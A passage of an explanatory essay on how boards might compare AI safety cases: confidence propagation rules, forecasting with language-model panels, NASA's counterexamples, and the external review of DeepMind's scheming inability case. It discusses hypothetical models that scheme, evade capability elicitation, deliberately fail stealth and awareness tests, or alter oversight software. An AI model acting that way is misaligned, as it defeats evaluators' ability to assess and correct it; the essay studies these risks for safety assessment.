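Good tests of the individual claims would nearly remove the difference between the original cases. With one independent test of each claim at x = 0.2, the probability that all three are true rises to 0.947 for P and 0.950 for Q. But the board could learn more about P by directly testing whether the agent can alter the oversight software. If the test showed that it could not, the probability that all three claims are true would be 0.86 even without the other tests, and P would be the stronger case. If the test showed that it could, that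 probability would be 0.125. Nešić and colleagues recommend finding such points in a network with sensitivity analysis, which identifies the probabilities that most affect belief in the top-level claim. In their example, it identified the claim whose evidence was missing.

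## How else are safety arguments compared?

The most direct alternative to a coherence score is the probability that the top-level claim is true. To estimate it, safety engineers assign a confidence to each claim at the bottom of the argument, then use those to calculate confidence in the claims above until they reach the top, a process they call propagation. A board wants to know this probability, which a coherence score doesn't estimate. However, the same starting confidences can produce very different estimates depending on the rule for combining them.

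### From the evidence to the top-level claim

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two simple rules for calculating confidence in an argument's top-level claim. One multiplies together the confidence in each subclaim. The other adds up the doubts about the subclaims (1 minus the confidence in each) and subtracts the total from 1. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, dated 29 December 2025, they no longer recommend either rule for general use, because both produce very low confidence and take little account of how the argument works.

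Their new method applies only to arguments that reviewers have already judged sound. It treats each subclaim as removing some of the doubt about the claim above it. In one example, that claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines that should never run but that a fault could trigger. The developer tests the program and also uses static analysis, which examines the code without running it:

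1. Testing alone makes the assessor 95% confident in the claim, and static analysis alone makes them 90% confident. The doubts are 5% and 10%.
2. If the two methods fail independently, the doubt that neither removes is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.
3. Confidence from both methods together is therefore 99.5%.
4. A side-claim states that the methods are diverse and independent enough. The assessor is 90% confident in it, and multiplying by 0.9 gives about 89.5%.

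The last figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But doubting that the two methods are independent is no reason to trust the tests less. If static analysis added nothing, the assessor would still have 95% from testing. Weighting that case at 10% and the case where the methods are independent at 90% gives about 99%.

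Step 2 can also give too high a figure, because each starting figure includes how probable the claim was before any evidence. If that prior probability was 0.7, Bayes' theorem gives 98.7% for two independent pieces of evidence of this strength, which leaves more than twice as much doubt as 99.5%. If the prior probability was 0.9, static analysis added nothing and the answer should be 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby's separate check on the weight of evidence should detect the problem in the second case, but might not in the first.

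For a step whose subclaims cover separate hazards, the method instead averages the confidence in the subclaims, weighting each by its hazard's share of the risk. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard carries 60% of the risk, another 30% and everything else 10%. If confidence in the respective subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%. Including a side-claim held with 99% confidence reduces this to 89.6%.

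They apply all their rules to three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Rule | Assumption about dependence | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | None | 0.55 |
| Multiply the confidences | Subclaims are independent | 0.61 |
| Multiply in sequence, each given the earlier ones | The assessor estimates the dependence (here 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
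| Weighted average (weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | Subclaims cover separate parts of the problem | 0.86 |
| Take the highest | One subclaim covers everything the others do | 0.90 |
| Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | Doubts are independent | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, even though the assessor's confidence in each subclaim stays the same. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules when the dependence is unknown, which seems essential if a board is comparing two cases. Otherwise a developer could win by calling its subclaims diverse while a competitor described similar ones as parts of a sequence. The independence assumption matters most when confidence is low. Two diverse subclaims, each held with 49% confidence, give a combined confidence of 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

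Assessors can also use propagated confidence, but not a coherence score, to help estimate risk. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula that averages the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, weighted by confidence in the argument. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000, the board is 95% confident in the argument, and the chance would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

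### An argument about cyber misuse

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Steve Barrett and five co-authors, February 2025) applies the two older rules to part of an argument that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. That part claims that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five more, and the developer to shut the system down within a day after that.

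Some of the probabilities in such an argument are forecasts, for instance of whether executives would shut down a profitable product. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and his co-authors replaced the experts with 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The instances answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

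The team first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and whose answers were known. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little. For example, someone who gives every question the same probability is perfectly calibrated if that proportion of the events happens.

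The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters would hold up. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the concerns that developers have incentives not to shut a system down (67%) and that serious attacks might go undisclosed (69%). It gave only 19% to the eighth, the possibility that models scheme and evade the fine-tuning used to draw out their abilities. Ten repetitions of the procedure produced similar figures, with standard deviations of four to seven points. Barrett and his co-authors count this consistency in the procedure's favour, but 50 instances of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.

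The team used assumed figures for the propagation. The three subclaims had probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 given their evidence, which fell to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 after allowing for doubts about side-claims. Multiplying the reduced probabilities gave a confidence of about 0.2 that the developer would meet the seven-day limit. Subtracting the doubts instead gave a negative number, which the team rounded up to 0.

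The new method does not help this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that each stage's estimate already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying the estimates is exactly right here and still gives about 22%. Summing the doubts gives 0, which is also a valid lower limit however the claims depend on each other, although Barrett and his co-authors wrote that both older rules assume independence.

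The fragment has only seven uncertain components, counting side-claims, but an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the top claim. At that level, multiplying the confidences would give only 60% for an argument with 70 components and less than 1% for one with 700. Some of this drop is justified, because an argument that needs 700 things to be true has many ways to fail. But under the older rules, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the result, even if the author added it to fill a gap. Shogenji's measure tends to err in the opposite direction, giving longer arguments higher scores.

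Practitioners are sceptical of such figures. Barrett and his co-authors cite a study in which Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view.

### NASA's counterexamples

The best-known criticism of confidence calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016). They examined twelve proposed methods. They tried to reproduce each method's example, then altered it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine. Two of the other three had no worked example they could repeat, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

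In many of the counterexamples, stronger claims hide one serious weakness. If an argument gives twenty hazards equal weight, with 95% confidence that each of the first nineteen is controlled and 5% confidence that the last one is, the average is 90.5%. A board that accepted anything above 90% would approve the system even though the developer had almost certainly failed to control one hazard.

Other results depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. Coherence measures have the same weakness when authors can split or merge claims.

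A third example used a method based on Bayesian networks. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that a list of hazards was complete. With 99.9% confidence in the list, confidence that the system was safe was 90.0%. With 0.01% confidence in the list, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, although the developer had almost certainly missed a hazard.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids all these results. It would multiply by the confidence in the hazard list, which gives 89.9% in the first version and 0.009% in the second. Reviewers would have rejected the argument that has one uncontrolled hazard before anyone calculated an average. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the splitting example contrived, because each tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. An assessor could also prevent the rise by giving the ten parts the same total weight as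 the original subclaim.

These are good answers to the examples, but they make the calculation depend on an earlier, unquantified judgement of soundness. Graydon and Holloway's larger complaint was about how the methods had been tested. They found an experiment for only one of the twelve methods. It involved 31 master's students, and the method's designers seem to have used the same data to set the method up and to assess it. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed after a presentation agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with worked examples, but Graydon and Holloway point out that such examples cannot establish that a method is reliable.

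### Reviews and counter-cases

The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case did not calculate a confidence figure. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they explain that such a figure is most useful once an argument is sound and someone has dealt with its defeaters, and they did not think this one had reached that point. Instead, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original:

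- DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the relevant abilities. The awareness tests are narrow, the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests, and a model's behaviour on particular tasks does not reveal everything it can do.
- Human oversight may not work as well for an AI system as for employees. The system can act faster and on a larger scale, and the people checking its output may get tired of alarms or trust it too readily.
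- Tests of a product are not enough by themselves. Aviation and nuclear regulators also expect evidence about how an organisation works and makes decisions.

A counter-case shows a board how several doubts combine into a reason not to deploy, which a list of objections does not do. It doesn't produce a ranking, but a board could compare two developers by how well each answers the strongest case against it.

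The review also found that the scope of an argument can be unclear even when its structure is explicit. In DeepMind's paper, the claim in the diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, but the text is mostly about harm through scheming. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for up to four months, but gave no measurable conditions for when the case would expire. A board comparing two cases would first have to establish the scope of each, since a narrow claim about one model is easier to support than a broad claim about several.

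The DeepMind reviewers say the closest work to their own is that of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, including one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The DeepMind reviewers had less contact with the developer than METR did, and they spent part of their time reconstructing information they thought the developer should have supplied, such as a description of the system and its surroundings.

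### Explanatory coherence

Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which he published in 1989, offers a way to compare a safety case with a counter-case without using probabilities. The assessor divides all the claims from both sides into those to accept and those to reject. Constraints between claims determine which division is best:

- A positive constraint links two claims that fit together, such as a hypothesis and an observation it explains. Accepting both or rejecting both satisfies it.
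- A negative constraint links two claims that contradict each other or compete. Accepting one and rejecting the other satisfies it.
- Observations have priority, which means that accepting one earns some weight by itself. The assessor can still reject an observation if it fits badly enough with everything else.

Each constraint has a weight, and the best division satisfies the greatest total weight.

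Suppose Gemini has failed a stealth test and an awareness test. The safety case explains both results by claiming that the model lacks the abilities, and the counter-case by claiming that it has them and failed on purpose. Let each observation and each explanatory link have a weight of 1, and the contradiction between the explanations a weight of 3. Suppose reviewers then find a record of the model's reasoning in which it mentions hiding an ability, which only the counter-case explains. These weights and the record are invented, and every row below accepts all the observations:

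| Explanation accepted | Weight satisfied by the two test results | Weight satisfied after adding the record |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the abilities | 7 | 8 |
| The model failed on purpose | 7 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |

The test results alone do not favour either explanation, but the record favours the counter-case. A probabilistic coherence measure could not compare them in this way, because it scores each set of claims separately and does not distinguish claims that describe observations from other claims.

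The result depends on the weights, and the theory gives no precise rule for choosing them. If the contradiction had a weight of only 1, the best division of the original claims would accept both explanations, although they cannot both be true. The assessor would also have to use the weights to reflect the quality of the tests and the initial plausibility of deliberate failure, both of which Bayes' theorem represents explicitly.

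Many links in a safety case are not explanations. For example, "Staff investigate every alarm" is a reason to think a system is safe, but it does not explain an observation, so an assessor would have to redraw much of the argument to apply the theory. The theory is also better suited to choosing between two accounts of one system than to ranking two developers' arguments about different systems, since those arguments can both be right. Finally, a safety case can be more coherent than its only rival and still be too uncertain to justify deployment.

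### Adding a coherence score to these methods

Shogenji's measure has a simple relation to the rule that multiplies confidences. Rearranging its definition gives:

P(all the claims are true) = product of their separate probabilities × Shogenji score

For an argument that depends on all its claims being true, the score is therefore the correction for assuming that the claims are independent. If two claims each have a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.49, but their joint probability could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, so the score could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.43. Calculating the score is extra work, however, because an assessor must first find the joint probability and could report that directly.

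Propagation combines subclaims that share a parent, so reviewers may never compare two claims in separate branches. In the cyber misuse argument, one branch might rely on staff to update the safety case within five days of an attack, while another relies on the same people to investigate alarms around the clock. Each claim could look reasonable to the person assessing its branch, but an attack would make it hard for both to hold. A reviewer could take pairs of claims from different branches and ask whether learning that one is true would make the other less likely. This question underlies the coherence score and is more useful than the number. Twenty claims form at most 190 pairs, which is manageable, but checking pairs would miss conflicts that involve three claims at once.

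For backup systems and diverse evidence, the reviewer should ask about failures instead. In the testing and static analysis example, the doubts were 5% and 10%, so assuming independence gave a 0.5% chance that both methods fail. Suppose the chance is really 2%, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty specification. The claims that the methods succeed then have a Shogenji score of only 1.02, which looks harmless, but the claims that they fail have a score of 4. Combined confidence from the two methods falls from 99.5% to 98%.

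A coherence score would be a poor substitute for the external review. The reviewers found real incidents that count against one of DeepMind's claims and noticed that a description of the system was missing. A score calculated from the document's claims would have revealed neither problem.
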